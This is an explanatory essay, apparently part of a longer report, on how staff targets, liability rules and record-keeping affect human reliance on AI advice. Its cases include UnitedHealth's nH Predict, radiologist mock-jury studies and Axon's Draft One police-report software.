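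When nurses stop asking, the employer loses what they know about the patients. Its records show close agreement with the system, which could mean the predictions are good or staff have given up objecting. The loss can become permanent if the software learns from past stays. Suppose a group of patients needs 18 days, the system predicts 14, and staff end the stays at 14. The next version learns from those stays, so it also predicts 14 and appears accurate, while patients still go home four days early.

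Employers have good reasons to examine overrides. Some nurses approve more days than others for similar patients, and nursing homes can profit from keeping people longer than necessary. But if managers only count overrides, they learn how often staff disagree with the system and give staff a reason to disagree less. They can learn about the patient and the system by checking whether an override was justified.

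### The 1% target

NaviHealth manages rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Much of the public evidence about its targets comes from *Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a series of investigations for the health news site STAT. The series is based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

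NaviHealth's case managers are mainly nurses and therapists. They enter a patient's diagnosis into nH Predict and answer questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The tool compares the patient with similar ones in a database of six million past patients, then estimates the care required, the length of stay and a discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it estimated a 17-day stay.

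An estimate like this can help a family arrange care at home, but many patients need longer than the average for people like them. In 2019 the tool estimated 16.6 days for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative".

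UnitedHealth bought NaviHealth in 2020. According to the internal documents, the 2022 goal for case managers was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the tool projected. For 2023, NaviHealth reduced the margin to less than 1%. It applied the margin to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients projected to stay 100 days in total could stay up to 101 days in total.

As Ross and Herman describe it, the target limited only days beyond the projected stay. A company mainly interested in accurate predictions would also have treated stays shorter than projected as errors. The 2023 target included patients who quickly returned to hospital. If those stays counted in full, a patient who went back after three of 15 projected days would have offset 12 extra days for other patients, so a medical setback could have improved a case manager's figures.

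A 1% margin is also much harder to meet for a small group of patients than for a large one. Suppose the tool projects 10 days for each patient and is right on average, but individual needs vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 days. If every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, chance alone would often push the total over the limit:

| Number of patients | Extra days allowed | Chance of missing the target |
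|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2% |

A NaviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data. At that scale, missing it would be good evidence that patients were staying longer than the tool projected. But the target also appeared in an individual case manager's goals for 2023, and a staff presentation tracked case managers' results month by month. One case manager had 27 patients at a time. Under the table's assumptions, a case manager with that many patients would miss the target 46% of the time even without making any mistakes.

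### Alleged discipline

Former employees told Ross and Herman they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. Her account supports the claim that the target mattered, but it doesn't show whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone.

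Staff also had reason to think objecting was pointless. Lynch and the other case managers interviewed said NaviHealth's physicians turned down most of their requests for longer stays. In 2021 employees complained internally that the company had stopped paying for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, even though staff had clearly marked them as not ready to leave. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

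NaviHealth also prepared case managers to defend the projections. A training document suggested that if a nursing home argued that sending a patient home would be unsafe, case managers could reply that the tool had already adjusted for severity and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question could serve that purpose if case managers were free to act on the answer.

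Patients' appeals could have revealed some of the needs that staff no longer reported. But Lynch said that NaviHealth tracked appeals by case manager, and that a supervisor told her she had too many. The company said it asks patients why they appeal so that it can find unresolved problems and improve its service.

Several former employees thought the tool itself was useful, and one supported it because patients generally want to go home, where their risk of infection is lower. They complained that managers treated its estimates as deadlines. A 2022 paper by Optum staff, including the executive who oversaw NaviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. Savings of that size could come from ending unnecessary stays, necessary ones, or both.

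### UnitedHealth's denial

UnitedHealth told STAT it does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said it considers many factors in appraisals, and that when case managers missed the target, supervisors looked into why.

The company gave a court a fuller account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Care coordinators, its name for the case managers, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to help plan a patient's discharge and set dates for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies for care, but they are responsible for the schedule.

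UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were therefore irrelevant to whether doctors relied on the tool. But coordinators affect the number of refusals, because they choose which cases to approve and which to send to a doctor. Suppose 100 patients reach their projected discharge dates. Without a target, coordinators refer 20 of them to doctors, who refuse to pay for more care in 12 cases. With a target, coordinators refer 50. Even if the doctors never look at the tool and refuse only 8 of the 30 additional cases, refusals rise from 12 to 20.

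Some of the 8 extra refusals might be correct, because the coordinators could have been too generous before. Either way, the target would have changed what happened to those patients, even though a doctor made every refusal.

Since January 2024, Medicare has explicitly required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances when deciding whether care is necessary. CMS told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. This limits the reasons an insurer can give for a refusal, but a target can still affect which cases staff question.

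### What the lawsuit may reveal

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2024) alleges that the company disciplines and fires employees who depart from the tool's projections. The complaint cites STAT for this allegation, so it is not an independent source.

The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. This figure appears to rest on the complaint's estimate that more than 90% of the refusals patients challenge are reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong.

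In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026), the plaintiffs said that UnitedHealth evaluates coordinators directly on how closely they follow the tool, and asked for records that could prove it. A judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

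The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of that request on March 9, 2026. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on the appraisal, pay and discipline of care coordinators and of medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The documents must go back to November 2017. UnitedHealth says it first used nH Predict for its own plans in July 2019, so the records could show whether rewards and penalties changed afterwards.

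The court declined to order disciplinary records for all NaviHealth employees, and it let UnitedHealth withhold the source code and data for the nH Predict tool. Appraisal forms are probably more useful than code for judging the pressure on staff, because code would not show what happened to a coordinator who disagreed with the tool. The court left the dispute over whether nH Predict determines coverage for later in the case.

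UnitedHealth originally had until March 30 to hand over the documents. The court extended the deadline to April 29 (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*) and granted a further extension in May. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

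### The rise in refusals

The plaintiffs also rely on figures from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, initially refused 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Its refusal rate for requests of all kinds rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the increase was concentrated in the kind of care NaviHealth managed.

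These figures can't show what effect the 1% target had. They cover refusals to admit patients to a facility, while the target concerned how long patients stayed after admission. NaviHealth also introduced the 1% target in 2023, after the period the figures cover. And they include rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. For skilled nursing facilities, where UnitedHealth does use the tool, refusals of admission rose from 1.4% to 12.6%.

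In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a separate model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that staff should review. Minutes of a company committee recorded faster reviews and more refusals, and attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

The rise in refusals doesn't closely match the introduction of nH Predict either. The company began using the tool in July 2019, but the refusal rate for post-acute care was only 10.9% in 2020, then rose to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. The pandemic may have held the 2020 figure down, because Medicare and some insurers temporarily relaxed their rules, but it does not easily explain why the 2022 rate was so far above the 2019 rate.

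More recent figures further weaken the link between nH Predict and the rise in refusals. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. If it had caused the rise, refusals should have fallen afterwards, unless another tool replaced it or staff kept applying the same standards. But UnitedHealthcare refused 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, slightly more than in 2022, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (July 2026).

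The refusal rate for post-acute care at UnitedHealthcare's competitor CVS stayed fairly stable between 2019 and 2022, so something at UnitedHealthcare itself seems to have changed. The letter also reports that when patients or their providers appealed a refusal of skilled nursing admission, UnitedHealthcare reversed it 99.7% of the time. This suggests that the first reviewers turned down many patients who qualified, although the refusals that nobody appealed may have been wrong less often.

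Researchers could test the target's effect better by studying NaviHealth's move from a 3% margin to a 1% margin. They could compare similar patients before and after the change to see whether stays became shorter and whether more patients returned to hospital. They would still need a comparison group unaffected by the change.

### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

Courts in China's Jiangsu province have used software that estimates a sentence from similar past cases and raises an alert when a judge's draft differs too much from the estimate. Senior court officials can then examine the case. The aim is to treat similar defendants alike, and an alert may catch a careless or corrupt sentence. It may also discourage a judge from giving an unusual sentence in a case that deserves one.

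The evidence for local alert systems is stronger than the evidence for a nationwide duty to justify disagreement with AI. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. But guidelines that China's Supreme People's Court issued that December described AI output as reference material and let users decide whether to rely on it. In March 2026 the court stated that judges are responsible for decisions. A judge who accepts that responsibility may still prefer a sentence that won't draw a superior's attention.

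### Paying for agreement, accuracy or use

Laboratory experiments support the idea that people reveal less of what they know when they are paid to agree. In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott had participants privately draw a ball from an urn and then take turns guessing aloud which of two urns it was. Participants copied earlier guesses more often when paid for matching the majority than when paid for being right. When pay depended on the majority being right, participants more often announced what their own ball suggested, which gave the group more information.

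Those participants were following other people, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested reliance on software in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). They used a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than those accountable for something else, such as speed, or for nothing. Accountability can therefore make people more careful with a system's advice if their employer judges them on whether they were right.

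Some employers now reward employees for using AI. In April 2025 the chief executive of Shopify, an online shopping company, told staff that it would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools, and would consider this in promotions to leadership roles. Using a tool is different from agreeing with it, but a consultant who copies the tool's answer gets the same credit for logging in as one who finds a mistake in it.

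## Who is blamed when advice was followed or refused

A case manager who stays close to the system's estimates may please a supervisor, but if a patient is harmed, a court or professional regulator may examine the same decisions. The court or regulator then has to divide responsibility among the user who made the decision, the deployer that introduced the system and the provider that built it. The software cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so any blame people want to place on it has to go to someone else.

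### User, deployer and provider

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that British doctors could bear all the liability for a software fault. In its invented example, a family doctor follows an AI's wrong advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient needs surgery for internal bleeding. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others, but other lawyers describe the law in similar terms.

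In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal initiative, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the statement to medicine. A court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision, and whether their opinion stands up to logical analysis. Doctors who did not understand the tool or failed to check its output are more likely to be found liable. A hospital trust is liable for its employees' negligence and also owes patients a duty of its own, so it probably cannot avoid liability by arguing that the software was defective. It can try to recover the money from the software provider afterwards.

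Patients have more trouble suing a tool's provider directly, because British product liability law mainly covers physical goods. A scanner with built-in AI may count as a product, but a chatbot probably does not. If a doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, the negligence claim may fail and leave the patient with nobody to sue. According to *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, claims are far more likely to target the NHS organisation that treated the patient than the developer.

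Contracts often shift responsibility further away from the vendor. Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts in Health Care* says vendors typically present their product as just a tool and try to disclaim liability for how customers use it. A health lawyer told Medical Economics (2026) that many contracts also require a physician to sign off on the product's recommendations. If a patient wins £400,000 from a hospital and the vendor has agreed to cover 60% of such losses, the hospital gets £240,000 back. If the vendor has disclaimed liability, the hospital may get nothing, and the vendor has less reason to spend money on fixing the fault.

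In a 2018 notice, Japan's health ministry treated AI as a tool and left final responsibility for diagnosis with the physician, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*. Several American states also make the professional ultimately responsible for accepting or refusing AI advice.

A label such as "guide only" is accurate if users have the time, information and freedom to decide against the system's advice. But adding the label does not remove other pressures to follow the advice, such as a default option on the screen or a target in staff appraisals. A nurse who has three minutes for each file, and whose appraisal depends on agreeing with the system, is still formally responsible for decisions that the deployer has largely shaped.

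From 9 December 2026, EU product liability law will treat software, including standalone AI, as a product, which will make it harder for providers to avoid responsibility. According to Medical Protection, providers will not be able to exclude this liability by contract. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court may presume one that is at least probable. Great Britain does not have to adopt these rules. In the United States, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, point to a 2026 Colorado law that divides responsibility between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to how far each was at fault.

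### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident far worse. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

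The operators made serious mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that leave out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

Case studies like this show that misplaced blame can occur, but not how common it is. Experiments suggest that people tend to hold a human more responsible when the other party is a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with a teammate. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility if the teammate was an AI than if it was another person. They did so even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The experiments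 best support the explanation that people saw the AI as less free to act differently.

People feel less responsible when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions each time, but for some participants an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

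A deployer could therefore put someone in a position where outsiders will blame them for a failure they do not feel responsible for. Faas and colleagues also warn that designers might add a pseudo-choice, an extra option that could never solve the problem, to make the arrangement look like real oversight.

To test how people reassign blame they first gave to an AI, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deleted a business's data. At first, participants could assign fault to the AI, and 36% did so in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

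Three participants began with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but only one of them moved the AI's whole share to the deployer:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second division, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second division, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

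In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share ended up with the user or the victim. Much of this comes from scaling up everyone's share in proportion, as the second participant in the table did and as American courts usually do when a party cannot pay. Only 27% of the judgements gave the user or victim more than proportional scaling would, and this is the better measure of misplaced blame. Even a small share can matter to a victim, because under contributory negligence, the strictest American rule, a victim who is 1% at fault receives nothing.

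### The missed brain bleed

When a professional has disagreed with a system, jurors can compare their conclusions. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 American adults judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, one version of each story left out AI. In the others, an AI had either caught or missed the abnormality, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

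In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants found the radiologist liable if the AI had caught the cancer and 63.5% if it had missed it too. The gap was wider in the brain bleed case. Bernstein's team used that case again in a 2026 follow-up with 282 people. This time the AI always caught the bleed, and the team varied when the radiologist had looked at the scan.

| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
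|---|---|
| 2025: no AI | 56% |
| 2025: AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| 2025: AI also missed it, error rate given | about 33% |
| 2025: AI caught the bleed | 72.9% |
| 2026: AI caught it, radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
| 2026: AI caught it, radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Jurors had some reason to be harsher when the AI had caught it, because that suggests the bleed was visible. But they heard about only one alert, which was correct, while a working radiologist sees many false ones. If 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, an AI that catches 27 of them and wrongly flags 7% of the healthy scans will raise about 95 alerts, about 68 of them false. A radiologist who dismisses an alert will often be right, but only the wrong dismissals lead to lawsuits.

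The error rate that helped radiologists when the AI had also missed the bleed was the false omission rate, the share of scans cleared by the AI that contain an abnormality. In the example, three of the 905 scans the AI clears contain a bleed, a rate of 0.3%. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect, and that error rates correct this impression and make jurors more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI. Another possible explanation for the drop from 50% to a third is that jurors who were told the AI rarely misses a bleed concluded that this one was unusually hard to see.

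The follow-up suggests that radiologists can protect themselves by recording a judgement before seeing the AI's result. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI. Jurors may have valued the independent opinion, or just given credit for reading the scan twice. An experiment in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result could separate these explanations.

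The extra reading takes time, and the patient in the story suffered brain damage with or without it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Radiologists who expect this treatment have a reason to go along with an alert they believe is false. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, as saying that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients then have unnecessary tests, and health care becomes more expensive.

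### Standard and unusual treatment

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen suggested that liability might have the opposite effect and make doctors wary of following AI. Negligence law tends to favour standard care, so a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from it could be more exposed to liability if the patient is harmed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this idea on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where the opinion of a court-appointed medical expert often decides a malpractice case.

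Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or refused the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 248 German physicians and 1,358 German adults.

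| Dose the patient received | Doctor's response to the AI | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted its advice | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Refused its advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Accepted its advice | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Refused its advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

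All three groups thought accepting advice to give the standard dose was more reasonable than refusing it. American adults gave accepting it an average rating of 5.45 and refusing it 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants judged accepting and refusing the advice about equally reasonable.

In the American averages, following the AI's advice added 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who refuses advice to give the standard dose therefore loses both advantages, while one who refuses advice to give a non-standard dose loses the first but gains the second, and the two nearly cancel out. German physicians gave more weight to the AI and rated a non-standard dose as highly as a standard one if the AI had recommended it.

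The evidence that accepting and refusing non-standard advice are judged equally is stronger for American adults than for German physicians. Among the Americans, the plausible difference ranged from 0.10 points in favour of refusing to 0.36 points in favour of accepting. Among the German physicians, it could be as high as 0.67 points in favour of accepting, almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty they gave for refusing standard advice.

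### Deciding whether to override

A doctor who wants to depart from both the AI's advice and standard practice needs an unusually good reason and should record it. Refusing an AI's nonstandard suggestion in favour of standard care carries much less legal risk. Even the least popular decision in the study had an average rating above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants did not treat refusal as unreasonable in itself.

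The experiments measure blame after harm has occurred, but a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is. If we apply the figures from the brain bleed case, a doctor loses 73% of lawsuits after wrongly refusing advice and 50% after wrongly following it. If the risk of harm is 2% for refusing and 4% for following, the chance of harm and a lost lawsuit is about 1.5% for refusing and 2% for following. In this example, refusing is safer for the patient and legally safer for the doctor.

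If refusing instead carries a 3% risk of harm, the chance that the patient is harmed and the doctor loses a lawsuit rises to about 2.2%. Following the advice is now legally safer for the doctor but still worse for the patient. With these figures, this conflict arises only when refusing is at least about two thirds as risky as following. Fear of blame therefore does the most damage in close cases, as it did for the bail judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The calculation assumes that patients are equally likely to sue whether the doctor followed or refused the advice, which may not be true.

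These findings count against the claim that liability stops doctors from following AI advice. They are compatible with the narrower worry that liability discourages hospitals and doctors from using AI at all. When a radiologist missed the brain bleed, 56% of mock jurors sided against them if no AI was used, and 73% did if an AI had caught it. A cautious radiologist might prefer not to have a system that could later serve as evidence against them. Once the hospital has installed it, the same radiologist has a reason to follow its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues asked only about systems that a hospital had already adopted.

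Avoiding AI may become risky too. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says a radiologist, for example, could face criticism for not using a system that finds tumours effectively. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor who declines to defer to a more accurate machine is not automatically negligent, because the legal test is what a human could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances.

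### Real claims and complaints

Unlike real jurors, mock jurors read a short story alone and online, without hearing opposing experts or arguing with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury sees them. Tacconelli and colleagues used a single cancer case and excluded nearly half of the American participants, for reasons such as failing attention checks. Their German physicians came from four university hospitals and may have less experience with legal disputes than court-appointed experts. The direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size, especially since the American findings repeated those of 2021.

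Real cases are only beginning to appear. In July 2026 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) described liability for AI as an area where few cases had reached the courts. NHS Resolution's guidance likewise notes that case law has not yet clarified the standard of care for doctors who use AI. In September the ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that NHS Resolution had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

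Professional regulators have also received complaints. HSJ (2026), a trade publication for the health service, reported that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight complaints about alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The regulator for nurses and midwives received four referrals in 2025 and one in the first part of 2026, and opened a full investigation into one of them. The published figures do not separate professionals who followed bad advice from those who refused good advice, so they cannot confirm the pattern in the experiments.

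The General Medical Council's guidance makes doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. A hospital may pay the compensation, but the doctor could lose their registration in a disciplinary case. By contrast, patients sued UnitedHealth over its staff's use of the tool nH Predict.

Records could decide many of these disputes. A patient must show what would probably have happened with proper care, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI displayed. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use and any reasons for following or overriding its recommendations. A doctor who records reasons only for overrides will have little evidence to offer a court after following advice that turned out to be wrong.

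## What a log must record to show influence

An ordinary log keeps only the advice and the final decision, so it doesn't show what the person thought before seeing the advice. A doctor's recorded reasons for following or refusing advice may not show this either. Suppose an insurer's system gives advice in 100 cases and the nurses' final decisions match it in 90, an acceptance rate of 90%. If 85 of those 90 decisions already matched before the nurses saw the advice, the advice changed five of them. If only 50 already matched, it changed 40.

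Whether nurses reach the system's answer on their own or change their minds to match it matters when the system goes wrong. If a faulty update made the system recommend stays that were too short, nurses who usually reach the same answer on their own would probably notice that the advice no longer matched their judgement. Nurses who had changed their minds in 40 earlier cases might follow the faulty advice in many new ones.

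The ten overrides are just as hard to interpret. A nurse may have disagreed with the advice from the start, or agreed at first and then changed their mind. RealPage's acceptance figures had the same weakness because they did not include the rents managers had in mind before seeing the recommendation.

Engineers often design logs to find software faults, which requires less information about people than showing influence does. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows that software sent a message, but not who authorised it or whether it contained private data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from how people and software share work, for example when it is unclear who makes the decision, and that a log of inputs, outputs and errors does not record these failures.

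### A record of one decision

A more useful log would record each stage of the decision, from the nurse's first judgement to the decision's effect on the nurse's appraisal. The table shows such a record for the nurse who started at 20 days of rehabilitation, saw a recommendation of 14 and approved 16.

| Field | Example entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| System version, objective and cut-off | Version 4.2; predicts length of stay; flags requests more than two days above the prediction | Would the same patient have got different advice last month? |
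| First judgement | 20 days, entered at 10:07 | What would the nurse have decided alone? |
| What the screen showed, and when | "14 days recommended", at 10:08 | Did the nurse judge the case before seeing the advice? |
| Escalation | Supervisor called at 10:12 | Did anyone press the nurse to change the decision? |
| Final decision | 16 days, at 10:15 | How far did the nurse move toward the advice? |
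| Time spent | 7 minutes before the advice, 7 after | Did the nurse have time to check the file? |
| Reason | "Climbed 12 stairs with one rail on Tuesday" | What evidence supports the decision? |
| Consequence for the nurse | Two extra days counted against the nurse in the March appraisal | Did disagreeing cost the nurse anything? |

The log must record the cut-off because a change to it can look like a change in patients. If an insurer raised its cut-off for extra care and refusals then rose, an investigator without the cut-offs could not tell whether the patients had become healthier or the insurer stricter.

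A language model may word its advice differently each time, so the log should keep the exact text and the system prompt used to produce it. It should also record defaults, such as 14 days already filled in on a form. Timestamps confirm that the nurse entered the first judgement before the advice appeared. The form should accept "not sure" as well as a number. Otherwise a nurse with no clear view has to invent a figure, and any move away from it will look like the system's influence.

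The time a person spends on a case is easy to record but also easy to misread. A nurse who approves a 40-page file in 20 seconds can't have read it, but 15 recorded minutes may include a phone call about another patient.

The form should ask the nurse to give one fact from the patient's file as a reason for agreeing or disagreeing with the tool, so that the log also covers cases in which the nurse accepted bad advice. A reason such as "agree with tool" would be of little use to a later reviewer.

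The supervisor's call and the appraisal may help explain why the nurse moved toward the advice. The nurse could have reconsidered the patient's case or given in to the supervisor, and a single record can't show which. But if nurses in hundreds of otherwise similar cases moved further toward the advice after a call than without one, pressure would be a likely explanation. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of oversight. They need to show who reviewed the case, what authority the reviewer had and where the reviewer could take a problem.

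Employers usually keep appraisals in personnel files, and the patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get them. A staff code in the log would let an authorised reviewer match an appraisal to the decisions it was based on.

Some systems produce advice in several steps, for example by looking up a coverage policy and then drafting a letter from it. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulated a chain in which one step retrieved information and a later step usually acted on it. An existing method, which picks the latest step with a measurable effect, picked the acting step in all 60 runs. Mahale's method picks the step whose change has the largest effect when the random choices in later steps are kept the same. It picked the retrieval step in 52 of the 60 runs.

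Both answers are defensible because the existing method finds where the outcome became settled, while Mahale's finds which step made the most difference. Mahale's method works on a past decision only if the log recorded the random choices as well as each step's output. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log captures the complete decision when several AI agents contribute.

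### Police reports and Draft One

Draft One, a product that the American Taser and body camera company Axon sells to police, originally did not keep even the advice it gave. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that the report is accurate, and submits it or pastes it into the department's own records system. In a July 2025 investigation, EFF found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so the department had the final report but could not tell which sentences the software had written.

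If a police report says that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen it or the software may have inferred it from the audio. An officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the software, and nobody could check whether the software wrote that part.

Axon deliberately designed the product this way. One of its product managers said in a recorded discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. Another Axon official argued that an officer using a word processor does not have to save every version of a report. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor writes every version, whereas a Draft One report has two authors. The word processor comparison works for the officer's own edits but not for text generated by a company's software. Axon's worry about disclosure was realistic,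 because defence lawyers can compare a saved draft with the final report. That also gives departments a reason not to save drafts unless the law requires it.

Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not produce a list of reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months by searching for the disclosure it requires in each one.

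California's SB 524, in effect since January 2026, sets rules for police reports written with AI. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524* notes that the law covers AI that drafts a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report, but not every use of AI by a public agency.

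The law defines the first draft as text produced solely by AI, so it records the AI's advice, not the officer's first judgement. A court can now see what the officer changed, but it still can't tell what the officer would have written without a draft, or whether an unchanged sentence matches what the officer remembered.

The original bill would have required departments to keep every version. A police lobbying group objected to the administrative burden, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI*, and legislators narrowed the bill.

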